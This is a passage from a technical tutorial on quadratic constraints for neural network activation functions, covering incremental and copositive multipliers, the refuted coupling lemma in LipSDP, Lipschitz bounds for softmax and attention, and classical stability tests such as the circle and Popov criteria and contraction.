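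Diagonal multipliers do not use everything that a sector bound implies. In *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) also describe polytopic multipliers. They write w = Δv, where Δ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, and allow any matrix M whose quadratic form in v and w is positive for every such Δ and every non-zero v. This gives infinitely many conditions, one for each Δ. If the diagonal entries of M that multiply the squares wᵢ² are all zero or negative, the form is concave in each entry of Δ, so for any fixed v it is smallest at some Δ whose entries are all 0 or 1. It is then enough to check the 2ⁿ matrices Δ of this kind, which is more than a million for 20 neurons.

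### Comparing two inputs

A sector bound hardly limits how far apart the outputs for two nearby inputs can be, but the slope restriction from Kalman's conjecture does. It requires every chord of the graph to have a slope between α and β:

α ≤ (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (a − b) ≤ β for all a ≠ b.

Write Δv = a − b for the change in input and Δw = φ(a) − φ(b) for the change in output. Multiplying out as for the sector gives

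(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0.

This is an incremental quadratic constraint. For slopes between 0 and 1 it becomes Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0, the inequality that ruled out a second solution of the loop equations in implicit networks. Setting b = 0 gives the sector bound for functions with φ(0) = 0. Sector bounds suit proofs about a single equilibrium, but proofs that compare two trajectories or two inputs need the incremental form. As before, multiplying each neuron's constraint by a nonnegative weight and adding the results gives a valid constraint for the whole network, ΔwᵀT(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0, where T is the diagonal matrix of weights.

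| Function | Formula | Sector | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, v) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, with 0 < ε < 1 | v if v ≥ 0, εv if v < 0 | ε to 1 | ε to 1 |
| tanh | (eᵛ − e⁻ᵛ)/(eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) | none; 0 to ¼ after subtracting ½ | 0 to ¼ |

The slope of the sigmoid σ is σ(1 − σ), which reaches its maximum of ¼ at v = 0. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid with slopes from 0 to 1, a correct but loose range. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives the tight upper limit of ¼. Using 1 instead of ¼ inflates a bound on the network's sensitivity by a factor of 4 for every hidden layer.

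### Local and offset sectors

Tanh comes close to the lower edge of its sector only for large inputs. If v stays between −1 and 1, the graph lies between the lines of slope tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and 1, so (w − 0.76v)(v − w) ≥ 0. This local sector is about a quarter as wide as the global one. The slope of the graph varies more on this interval, from 1 − tanh²(1) ≈ 0.42 to 1, because the graph is flatter at v = 1 than the line from the origin to that point.

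If the equilibrium input v\* isn't zero, we can draw the two lines through the point (v\*, w\*) on the graph. The offset sector is

(w − w\* − α(v − v\*))(β(v − v\*) − (w − w\*)) ≥ 0.

The loop x_{t+1} = f(x_t) with the two-neuron network f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5 has its equilibrium at x\* ≈ 0.715, with neuron inputs −1.715 and 0.285. While x stays within 1 of x\*, each neuron's input stays within 1 of its equilibrium value. The resulting ranges are, to two decimals:

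| | Range of input | Offset sector | Local slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −2.72 to −0.72 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.62 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.72 to 1.29 | 0.58 to 0.98 | 0.26 to 1 |

Without the limit on x, both neurons would have the range 0 to 1, and a test would have to allow for neuron 1 responding more strongly than neuron 2, which cannot happen near this equilibrium. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses such differences by extending a sensitivity test to separate slope bounds for each neuron in each layer. A local constraint holds only while the inputs stay in range. A proof that uses it must also show that they do, and its conclusion covers only inputs or starting states for which they do.

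### Neurons that share one function

Diagonal multipliers would be valid even if every neuron had a different activation function. Most networks use the same one throughout, which rules out some signals that the diagonal constraints allow. For example, two neurons with inputs v = (1, 1) and outputs w = (0, 1) each satisfy wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0, but one function cannot return both 0 and 1 for the same input.

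If φ has slopes from 0 to 1, the points (vⱼ, wⱼ) and (vₖ, wₖ) of any two neurons lie on one graph, so the chord between them satisfies

(wⱼ − wₖ)(vⱼ − vₖ − (wⱼ − wₖ)) ≥ 0.

For the outputs (0, 1) the left side is −1, so this constraint excludes them. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, add such constraints for all pairs, with nonnegative weights, to the constraints for the individual neurons. The sum has the form

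wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0,

where Q is no longer diagonal. Each pair contributes a negative entry off the diagonal and equal positive amounts on it. The result is a doubly hyperdominant matrix, meaning that no entry off the diagonal is positive and that no row or column has a negative sum.

The inequality also holds for doubly hyperdominant matrices that are not symmetric. Since φ has slopes from 0 to 1, both w and v − w increase, or at least never decrease, as v increases. The neuron with the larger w therefore also has the larger v − w, apart from ties. Multiplying two lists of numbers in matching order and adding up the products gives at least as large a total as any other pairing. With three neurons and u = v − w, for example,

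w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ ≥ w₁u₂ + w₂u₃ + w₃u₁,

which is the constraint for the matrix Q with rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). For functions with these slopes and φ(0) = 0, the doubly hyperdominant matrices are the largest class for which wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0 always holds. A test can thus choose up to n² weights instead of n, which makes it less conservative but slower.

However, the constraint for a pair of neurons is guaranteed only if both have the same function, and the shifted functions φ̃ᵢ generally differ from neuron to neuron. If both inputs of the two-neuron network rise by 1 from equilibrium, the outputs rise by about 0.32 and 0.58. The quadratic expression for the pair is then −(0.32 − 0.58)² ≈ −0.07, but the constraint requires it to be nonnegative.

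### The error in LipSDP

The same mistake, in a form that is harder to see, got into LipSDP, the method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. LipSDP uses a semidefinite program to compute an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Its authors wanted to use the fact that all neurons share one activation function. Their Lemma 1 therefore states that the incremental constraint

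2ΔwᵀT(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0

holds for diagonal T and also for T with coupling terms λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, where eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For two neurons and T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, this becomes

2(Δw₁ − Δw₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) ≥ 0.

The invalid constraint resembles the valid constraint for a pair of neurons, with v and w replaced by their changes. The valid constraint compares two points on one graph, but the invalid one compares the changes of two neurons that may start at different places on the graph, where an equal change in input can have very different effects.

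Pauli and colleagues refuted the lemma in 2020 with two ReLU neurons. Let their inputs change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Both inputs rise by 1, so Δv = (1, 1). The first neuron's output stays at 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 1, so Δw = (0, 1). The left side is then

2 · (0 − 1) · (0 − (0 − 1)) = −2,

which is negative. (Pauli and colleagues start from (−1.5, 0) instead and print the value −2. For that input the form equals −3, which refutes the lemma equally well.)

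They also showed that the error can produce a badly wrong certificate. Their example is the same two-neuron network f, whose weights they chose so that it approximates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93, so its Lipschitz constant is about 0.93. To prove that √ρ is an upper bound, LipSDP looks for a T that makes

Δf² − ρΔx² + 2ΔwᵀT(Δv − Δw) ≤ 0

for all Δx and Δw. Both neurons receive −x plus a constant, so Δv₁ = Δv₂ = −Δx, and the output changes by Δf = Δw₂ − Δw₁. With the coupled T above, the third term is −2(Δw₁ − Δw₂)², and the whole expression is

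−(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² − ρΔx².

This is never positive, however small ρ is, so the method would certify a Lipschitz constant as close to 0 as we like for a function that falls from 1.02 to below 0. The two inputs always change by the same amount, so the false constraint requires the two outputs to change by the same amount too, which would make f constant.

We can take T to be the identity, since it is diagonal. The expression for the same network then becomes −ρΔx² − 2Δx(Δw₁ + Δw₂) − (Δw₁ + Δw₂)². For ρ = 1 this is −(Δx + Δw₁ + Δw₂)², which is never positive, so the corrected method proves a bound of 1, close to the true 0.93.

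Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the bounds from full coupling almost coincided with lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, and took this as a sign of accuracy. But a false constraint also lowers the bound, so it can make a method look accurate. A safer check is to evaluate each constraint at many random inputs, since a single negative value refutes it. The diagonal versions of LipSDP are sound, and later work uses them. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), for instance, notes that its T must be diagonal, unlike in the 2019 theorem.

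Coupled incremental constraints do exist, but they look different. One that holds for ReLU, from Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, is

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

If the two inputs move in the same direction, the outputs do too, so both terms are at least 0. If the inputs move in opposite directions, Δw₁Δw₂ is at least Δv₁Δv₂ because neither output moves further than its input, so the left side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂².

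### The complete set for ReLU

ReLU has properties that other functions with slopes from 0 to 1 lack. With w = φ(v):

- w ≥ 0 (positivity).
- w ≥ v (positive complement).
- w(v − w) = 0 (complementarity), because w is always either 0 or v.
- φ(βv) = βφ(v) for every β ≥ 0 (homogeneity).

Complementarity is an equation, so its weights may have either sign. Positivity and the positive complement are linear inequalities, and multiplying them in pairs gives the quadratic constraints wⱼwₖ ≥ 0, (wⱼ − vⱼ)(wₖ − vₖ) ≥ 0 and wⱼ(wₖ − vₖ) ≥ 0 for any two neurons j and k. Together with complementarity, these imply every constraint given by a doubly hyperdominant matrix Q. The off-diagonal entries of Q are never positive, and neither are the terms wⱼ(vₖ − wₖ) they multiply, so the products are nonnegative. The diagonal entries multiply terms that are zero by complementarity.

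Homogeneity allows us to rescale the neurons, which enlarges the doubly hyperdominant class. For example, doubling the second neuron's signals turns the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into one with rows (1, −2) and (−2, 4), whose first row has a negative sum. Once the products above are available, homogeneity adds no new constraints, because rescaling a nonnegative weight leaves it nonnegative.

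Leaky ReLU has similar constraints. Richardson, Turner and Gunn, in *Analysis of Lurie Systems with Magnitude Nonlinearities*, write it as ½(1 + ε)v + ½(1 − ε)|v|, so the linear term can move into the linear block, leaving |v| as the only nonlinearity. The quantities |v| + v and |v| − v are nonnegative and their product is zero, as with w and w − v for ReLU.

In their paper on complete sets, Vahedi Noori and colleagues look for all the quadratic constraints that ReLU satisfies. For one neuron with input v and output w, let M have the rows (p, q) and (q, r). If v is positive, then w = v and the quadratic form is (p + 2q + r)v². If v is negative, then w = 0 and the form is pv². ReLU therefore satisfies the constraint exactly when p ≥ 0 and p + 2q + r ≥ 0.

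With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs for v. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the signs, 1 or −1, and let a be the vector of the absolute values of v. Then

v = Da, w = ½(I + D)a,

and the quadratic form in v and w becomes a form aᵀM_D a in a alone, with

M_D = (D, ½(I + D)) M (D, ½(I + D))ᵀ.

Here (D, ½(I + D)) denotes the two diagonal blocks side by side. Since a can be any vector without negative entries, ReLU satisfies the constraint exactly when each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns gives aᵀM_D a ≥ 0 for all a ≥ 0. A symmetric matrix with this property is called copositive.

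With at least two neurons, ReLU and its flipped copy, −φ(−v) = min(0, v), are the only functions acting on each neuron separately that satisfy every constraint in the complete set. No quadratic constraint can separate these two, because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). This matters little for stability, since replacing the state x with −x turns a loop with ReLU into the same loop with the flipped copy, so one loop is stable exactly when the other is.

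Copositivity is hard to check. A computer can check that xᵀSx ≥ 0 for all x by finding the eigenvalues of S, but a copositive matrix only has to satisfy this inequality for nonnegative x, so it may have negative eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) has the eigenvalue −1, but it is copositive because 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0 whenever x₁ and x₂ are nonnegative. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. A single nonnegative x with xᵀSx < 0 proves that S isn't copositive, but no known algorithm settles every case in polynomial time.

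The usual remedy is to require that the matrix be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. Any such sum is copositive, and a semidefinite program can search for one. Ebihara and colleagues used this condition to bring copositive multipliers into stability tests for recurrent ReLU networks. Every copositive matrix of size up to 4 is such a sum, but from size 5 on some are not, so the test may miss valid constraints.

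The relaxation still leaves 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the complete set suits only small networks. A second set, which takes less computation, combines complementarity with one copositive matrix of size 2n acting on the nonnegative vector (w − v, w). Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared the two sets on a loop with four states and four ReLUs, where a factor α scales the effect of the ReLUs. They proved stability for α up to about 0.70 with the second set and up to about 1.10 with the complete set. Computing 20 gain bounds took 17.5 seconds with the second set and 22.1 with the complete one, and this difference would grow quickly with more neurons.

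A complete set of incremental constraints also exists, and it requires 4ⁿ copositivity conditions because the two inputs have separate sign patterns. For a network with three ReLUs, diagonal multipliers gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 seconds, and the complete set gave 1.1817 in 3.6 seconds. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is exact to the digits shown. All these constraints apply to one time step at a time. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends them to products of signals from different time steps.

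### Softmax and sorting functions

Some functions in neural networks act on several signals jointly. Softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, where output i is e^(vᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(vⱼ). If another input rises while vᵢ stays the same, output i falls, so Δvᵢ = 0 and Δwᵢ < 0. Then Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) equals −Δwᵢ², which is negative and violates the constraint for a single neuron.

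The sum of these expressions over all outputs is never negative, though. Softmax is the gradient of a convex function, the logarithm of the sum of the e^(vⱼ), and Fazlyab and colleagues use this to obtain

Δwᵀ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

In a test, this constraint can be multiplied only by a single weight common to all outputs. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is ½, where much of the literature had assumed 1. Because softmax is the gradient of a convex function, this tightens the constraint to Δwᵀ(½Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

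MaxMin takes two numbers and returns the larger one first and the smaller one second. GroupSort does the same for longer lists by sorting them. Designers of networks with a small Lipschitz constant like these functions because sorting never shrinks a gradient. We can write MaxMin with two ReLUs as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + φ(x₁ − x₂), min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − φ(x₂ − x₁),

and apply the slope constraints to each. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, found that this yields a Lipschitz bound of √2, although the true constant is 1. The two ReLUs receive opposite inputs, so whenever one is active the other is not. Separate constraints also allow both to be inactive, in which case the output is (x₂, x₂), whose length can be √2 times that of the input.

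Their remedy uses two properties of sorting. Within each group, the outputs never move further than the inputs, so |Δv|² − |Δw|² ≥ 0, and the sum of the outputs equals the sum of the inputs, which gives equations whose weights can have either sign. For a single pair under MaxMin, Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtain the complete set of constraints using only two eigenvalue conditions. MaxMin leaves the pair unchanged on one half of the plane and swaps it on the other. A quadratic form has the same value at v and −v, so if it is nonnegative on half of the plane, it is nonnegative on all of it, and no copositivity condition is needed.

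### Attention

Attention is the layer with which a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, combines information from different tokens, the pieces into which it divides a text. It computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where Q, K and V are three linear functions of the same input, d is the length of the rows of Q and K, and softmax acts on each row. The signals multiply each other twice, first in QKᵀ and then when the softmax weights multiply V. Activation functions only ever receive a weighted sum of signals, so an LFT with fixed weights and scalar functions does not capture these products.

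Moreover, attention has no global slope bound. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that it is not Lipschitz, so a small change in the input can change the output by an arbitrarily large factor. Two tokens that are single numbers x₁ and x₂ are enough to see it. With all weights and d equal to 1, the first output is

(e^(x₁²) x₁ + e^(x₁x₂) x₂) / (e^(x₁²) + e^(x₁x₂)).

When unscaled dot-product self-attention acts on two scalar tokens x₁ and x₂, which also serve as the queries, keys and values, the first output changes with x₁ at the rate ½ + x₂²/4 at x₁ = 0. This rate is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and grows without limit as x₂ increases. So no incremental quadratic constraint that bounds the change in output Δw by a fixed multiple of the change in input Δv can hold for all inputs. The output itself is never longer than the longest row of the value matrix V, because the softmax weights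 add up to 1 and each output is an average of the rows of V. This bound can help prove that the signals stay bounded, but not that two trajectories approach each other.

Incremental bounds are possible if the inputs are bounded. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any ball of inputs, but the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Another option is to change the layer. The 2020 paper proposes attention that compares tokens by distance instead of by product, which makes it Lipschitz. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) divides by d instead of √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz in a suitable norm as long as the inputs have norm 1. Its transformers, with up to 145 million parameters, performed well only after the designers relaxed the bound of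 1 on each layer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026) still lists attention as the only standard layer of feedforward networks that is not Lipschitz.

Two papers from 2026 deal with transformers inside a control loop. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026) avoids describing attention by a quadratic constraint and instead bounds how strongly the output of the whole transformer reacts to changes in its input. *Successive convex optimization for transformer encoder model predictive control* (2026) does use quadratic inequalities. It writes the product of a row a of softmax weights and a column b of values as a difference of two squares,

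a·b = ¼|a + b|² − ¼|a − b|².

The product can be written as a difference of two squares. Each square is convex, so its tangent at any chosen point never lies above it. Replacing the first square by its tangent gives a lower bound on the product, and replacing the second gives an upper bound. Both bounds are quadratic and hold for all signals, but they are tight only near the chosen point, so the controller recomputes them as its solution changes.

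## Testing stability: from Lyapunov functions to matrix inequalities

A quadratic constraint limits the outputs that the activation functions can return, and a Lyapunov function proves stability if it decreases along every trajectory. When the Lyapunov function is also quadratic, one matrix inequality can express both conditions, and a computer can search for a Lyapunov function that satisfies it.

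### The basic test

Take a Lur'e system in discrete time and write x⁺ for the state one step after x:

x⁺ = Ax + Bw,  v = Cx,  w = φ(v).

Each component of φ lies in the sector from 0 to 1. We try V = xᵀPx with a positive definite P. In one step V changes by

(Ax + Bw)ᵀP(Ax + Bw) − xᵀPx.

This change must be negative for every x other than 0 and every w that a function in the sector could return, which means every w with wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 at each neuron. We therefore add the term 2wᵀΛ(Cx − w), where Λ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative weights, and require the sum to be negative for all x and w that are not both zero. Collecting terms gives a symmetric matrix with one block row and one block column each for x and w:

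| | x | w |
|---|---|---|
| x | AᵀPA − P | AᵀPB + CᵀΛ |
| w | BᵀPA + ΛC | BᵀPB − 2Λ |

If some P and Λ make this matrix negative definite, V falls at every step, because the added term is never negative for outputs that the sector allows. The equilibrium x = 0 is then globally asymptotically stable for every φ in the sector. The unknowns P and Λ appear linearly in the matrix, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality. The proof applies to each step separately, so it also covers a φ that changes from step to step.

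Control theorists call the trick of adding weighted constraints the S-procedure. The Stanford lecture notes *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) describe it for general quadratic forms. To show that zᵀF₀z ≥ 0 whenever zᵀF₁z ≥ 0, it is enough to find a number τ ≥ 0 for which F₀ − τF₁ has no negative eigenvalue. The converse also holds if zᵀF₁z is positive for at least one z, but it is much harder to prove. With several constraints F₁, …, Fₖ, finding such a set of weights is still sufficient, but the claim can be true even when none exists.

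For a loop with one nonlinearity, the basic test finds a quadratic V whenever a single V works for the whole sector. With several nonlinearities, it may miss a V that exists. Stanford's *Analysis of systems with sector nonlinearities* (2009) illustrates the test's accuracy with three integrators in a ring, where the nonlinearity on each link has a gain between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The notes bound the total squared length of the state over time from a fixed starting point, which equals 1.00 when δ = 0. For δ = 0.05, the LMI gives an upper bound of 1.65, and a simulation with deliberately unfavourable nonlinearities reaches 1.49. From about δ = 0.15, the LMI has no solution.

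### A loop with one state

Consider the loop

x⁺ = 0.5x − φ(x),

so that A = 0.5, B = −1 and C = 1. With P = 1 and the weight Λ = 1, the matrix of the basic test has the rows (−0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, −1). Its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so it is negative definite and the loop is absolutely stable. A direct calculation agrees. Any φ in the sector acts on a given x like a gain k between 0 and 1, so x⁺ = (0.5 − k)x, and the distance to 0 at least halves at every step.

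The test can also find this speed. If we replace −P in the upper left corner by −ρ²P, a solution proves that √V is multiplied by at most ρ at each step. With Λ = 1, the test proves ρ ≈ 0.71. With Λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, every entry of the matrix is zero, so the inequality just holds and proves the true factor of 0.5. The test is also exact for larger nonlinearities. If αφ(x) replaces φ(x), a solution exists for every positive α below 1.5. At α = 1.5, the function φ(x) = x gives x⁺ = −x, which does not converge.

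The small-gain test is cruder and fails on this loop. It checks whether a signal must shrink on its way around the loop, ignoring the signs of the signals. All it uses about φ is that |φ(x)| ≤ |x|, which is the sector from −1 to 1. This gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + |x| = 1.5|x|, which doesn't prove that x shrinks.

The matrix test also fails on that larger sector. The constraint is now v² − w² ≥ 0, and with P = 1 and weight λ the matrix has rows (λ − 0.75, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1 − λ). For it to be negative definite, λ would have to be both less than 0.75 and greater than 1, which is impossible. The failure is correct, because the sector from −1 to 1 contains φ(x) = −x, which gives x⁺ = 1.5x, so any nonzero state grows without bound.

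The small-gain test does work after a loop transformation that moves the linear term Lv from φ(v) into the linear block, leaving ψ(v) = φ(v) − Lv. The chapter *Absolute stability* shows that φ lies in the sector from L − γ to L + γ exactly when |ψ(v)| ≤ γ|v|. With L = γ = 0.5, the loop becomes x⁺ = −ψ(x), where |ψ(x)| ≤ 0.5|x|.

### The circle criterion

Before computers could solve matrix inequalities, engineers tested loops with a graph. If the signal w oscillates at a steady frequency θ, a stable linear part produces an oscillation v at the same frequency, with a different size and delay. One complex number records both changes, the value at z = e^{iθ} of the transfer function

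G(z) = C(zI − A)⁻¹B.

The Nyquist plot is the closed curve that G(e^{iθ}) traces in the complex plane as θ goes from 0 to 2π. For the loop x⁺ = 0.5x − φ(x), G(z) = −1/(z − 0.5), and the curve is a circle that crosses the real axis at −2 and ⅔.

For one nonlinearity in the sector from 0 to 1 and a stable A, the circle criterion proves absolute stability if the real part of G(e^{iθ}) is below 1 at every θ. The example meets this condition because its largest real part is ⅔. Dividing the limit 1 by this value gives 1.5, the largest α found above.

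For other sectors, a circle replaces the line at 1. A constant gain k makes the loop oscillate when G(e^{iθ}) = 1/k at some θ, so the curve must avoid the points 1/k for all gains k in the sector. For a sector from α to β with 0 < α < β, the curve must avoid the disc whose diameter runs from 1/β to 1/α, and if A is unstable it must also go around the disc the right number of times. For the sector from −1 to 1, the curve must stay inside the unit circle, which is the small-gain condition |G| < 1. The example violates this condition at θ = 0, where |G| = 2. Boyd and colleagues credit G. Zames and I. W. Sandberg with introducing the small-gain criteria in the 1960s.

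Published versions of these tests differ in sign and scale. Many textbooks feed back −φ(v) instead of φ(v), which changes the sign of B and G, so the condition for the sector from 0 to 1 becomes Re G > −1. The Stanford version uses the sector bound (w − αv)(w − βv) ≤ 0 and subtracts it with a weight τ, which equals 2Λ for the sector from 0 to 1. In continuous time, the matrix of the basic test has diagonal blocks AᵀP + PA for x and −2Λ for w, with PB + CᵀΛ in the upper right. The curve is G(iω) for all real frequencies ω.

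### The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma

The circle criterion and the basic test are the same condition in two forms, as the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma proves. Suppose A has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1, and fix Λ. A symmetric P that satisfies the basic inequality exists exactly when

Re w\*Λ(G(e^{iθ})w − w) < 0

for every θ and every complex vector w ≠ 0, where w\* is the conjugate transpose of w. If A is stable, such a P is automatically positive definite, because the corner AᵀPA − P is negative definite. For one nonlinearity Λ is a positive number, which we can divide out, leaving Re G < 1.

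One direction of the lemma has a short proof. Let w be the amplitude of an oscillation with frequency θ, and let x be the amplitude of the state it produces. One step multiplies the state by e^{iθ}, so Ax + Bw = e^{iθ}x. Since e^{iθ} has magnitude 1, x\*Px is the same before and after the step, and all terms with P cancel. Only the multiplier term 2 Re w\*Λ(Cx − w) remains, and it must be negative by the basic inequality. The other direction, that a P exists whenever the inequality holds at every frequency, is difficult to prove. V. A. Yakubovich proved the lemma for strict inequalities in 1962, and Kalman proved the nonstrict case in 1963, both for a single input signal. In 1964 V. M. Popov, and independently F. R. Gantmakher and Yakubovich, extended the result to several input signals.

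The lemma let engineers in the 1960s tell from a graph whether P existed. According to Boyd and colleagues, by 1970 researchers could also solve the inequality through a Riccati matrix equation, which reduces to finding the eigenvalues of one larger matrix. Today the lemma is mostly useful in the opposite direction, for converting a condition at infinitely many frequencies into a single finite matrix inequality. A solver can then choose the weights for many neurons at the same time as P.

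### Popov's criterion

The carriage on its rail, with the sector from 0 to 1, fails the circle criterion by a wide margin. Its equations y' = s and s' = −y − 0.1s − 3w give

G(iω) = −3/(1 − ω² + 0.1iω),

whose real part reaches about 14.3 near ω = 1.05. The criterion therefore covers only sectors from 0 to k with k below 1/14.3 = 0.07. Beyond that point, by the KYP lemma and the exactness of the S-procedure for one constraint, no single quadratic V works for the whole sector.

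The limit is reasonable if the gain may change with time, because the timetable already speeds the carriage up with a gain of 0.12 on the way back. For a fixed curve, however, the energy argument proved stability for any φ whose output never has the opposite sign to its input.

To put that argument in matrix form, we add the Lur'e–Postnikov integral to the quadratic function:

V = xᵀPx + 2Σηᵢ ∫₀^{vᵢ} φᵢ(r) dr,  ηᵢ ≥ 0.

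The integral for neuron i changes at the rate wᵢvᵢ', and v' = C(Ax + Bw), so the new terms are again quadratic in x and w. With H as the diagonal matrix of the weights ηᵢ, the test in continuous time requires the following matrix to be negative definite:

| | x | w |
|---|---|---|
| x | AᵀP + PA | PB + CᵀΛ + AᵀCᵀH |
| w | BᵀP + ΛC + HCA | HCB + BᵀCᵀH − 2Λ |

For the carriage, setting P = ½I, η = 1.5 and Λ = 0 makes every entry of the matrix zero except the s² entry, which is −0.1. This reproduces the energy calculation. The matrix is only negative semidefinite, so the proof must also show that the carriage cannot stay at rest away from the mark.

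In terms of frequencies, v' is iω times v, so the integral multiplies G by a factor. Popov's criterion for one nonlinearity in the sector from 0 to k asks for a number q ≥ 0 such that

Re[(1 + iωq)G(iω)] < 1/k for every ω.

With q = 0 this is the circle criterion. For the carriage, q = 10 makes the left side −3/((1 − ω²)² + 0.01ω²), which is negative at every frequency, so the criterion holds for every k. When q ≠ 0, φ must not change with time, since otherwise the integral would change even while v is constant. Narendra and Taylor therefore treat Popov's criterion under nonlinear systems and the circle criterion under time-varying ones.

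In discrete time v jumps from one value to the next, and the sector bound doesn't limit how much the integral of φ changes between them. It helps to restrict the slope of φ as well. If φ never decreases, its integral Φ is convex, so Φ(v⁺) − Φ(v) ≤ w⁺(v⁺ − v), which is quadratic once we include the next output w⁺ among the signals. Tsypkin's criterion, a discrete-time counterpart of Popov's, uses this kind of bound.

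It does not always improve on the circle criterion. Vahedi Noori and colleagues quote results for a two-state loop in which a factor α scales a function φ with slopes from 0 to 1. Both criteria prove stability up to α = 0.651, but the loop is stable for every such function up to α = 1.087, where φ(v) = v makes it oscillate. Proofs of stability between these two values use constraints that connect signals at different times.

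With several nonlinearities, the S-procedure may fail to find a Lur'e–Postnikov function even when one exists. Boyd and colleagues report that L. B. Rapoport found exact conditions for one to exist, but that the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of nonlinearities.

### Recurrent networks as Lur'e systems

In 1984 J. J. Hopfield described a circuit of neurons with symmetric weights that settles into one of several stable states, which can serve as memories. Other researchers used such circuits to solve optimization problems, where a second stable state is a wrong answer. In *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Absolute Stability of Neural Networks* (1994), M. Forti, S. Manetti and M. Marini asked when a circuit of this type has one globally attracting equilibrium for every constant input and every activation function in a broad class of increasing functions. They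 proved that, for symmetric weights W, this holds exactly when W has no positive eigenvalue.

*Lur'e Systems with Multilayer Perceptron and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1999), by J. Suykens, J. Vandewalle and B. De Moor, extends the analysis to continuous-time recurrent networks with two hidden layers, which arise when one network models a machine and another controls it. It gives matrix inequalities for absolute stability and for dissipativity, a property that limits how much energy a system can put out by how much it takes in. *Standard Representation and Unified Stability Analysis for Dynamic Artificial Neural Network Models* (2018), by K.-K. Kim, E. Ríos Patrón and R. D. Braatz, puts the common types of recurrent network into one Lur'e form. Its LMIs certify more networks than earlier conditions did because they also use local limits on the slopes of the activation functions and the fact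 that functions such as tanh are odd.

### Contraction

All these results concern one equilibrium. A recurrent network that processes a changing input may never be at rest, and the useful question is then whether it forgets how it started. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories under the same input approach each other exponentially. With the length |x|_P = √(xᵀPx), contraction at rate c > 0 in continuous time means

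|x(t) − x̃(t)|_P ≤ e^{−ct}|x(0) − x̃(0)|_P

for any two trajectories x and x̃. In discrete time each step multiplies the distance by at most a factor ρ < 1.

The proof repeats the basic test with differences. Let Δx, Δv and Δw be the differences between two trajectories in state, activation input and activation output. Then Δx⁺ = AΔx + BΔw. The incremental constraint for slopes from 0 to 1, Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0, has the same matrix as the sector constraint, so the inequality for contraction is the basic test with ρ²P in place of P. When the activation functions have slopes from 0 to 1, a solution of the basic test therefore proves contraction as well as stability. For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x − φ(x) is contracting with ρ = 0.5.

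Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, worked out these inequalities for two standard models. In a firing-rate network the weights act before the activation function, and in a Hopfield network they act after it:

x' = −x + φ(Wx + Bu) (firing rate)

x' = −x + Wφ(x) + Bu (Hopfield)

Their discrete-time versions are x⁺ = φ(Wx + Bu) and x⁺ = Wφ(x) + Bu. In all of them u is the outside input. For each model and each kind of time, Gokhale and colleagues consider activation functions with slopes from −1 to 1, and the narrower class with slopes from 0 to 1, which never decrease. That makes eight inequalities. Here are the four for firing-rate networks, as rows of a matrix that must have no positive eigenvalue:

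| Slopes | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
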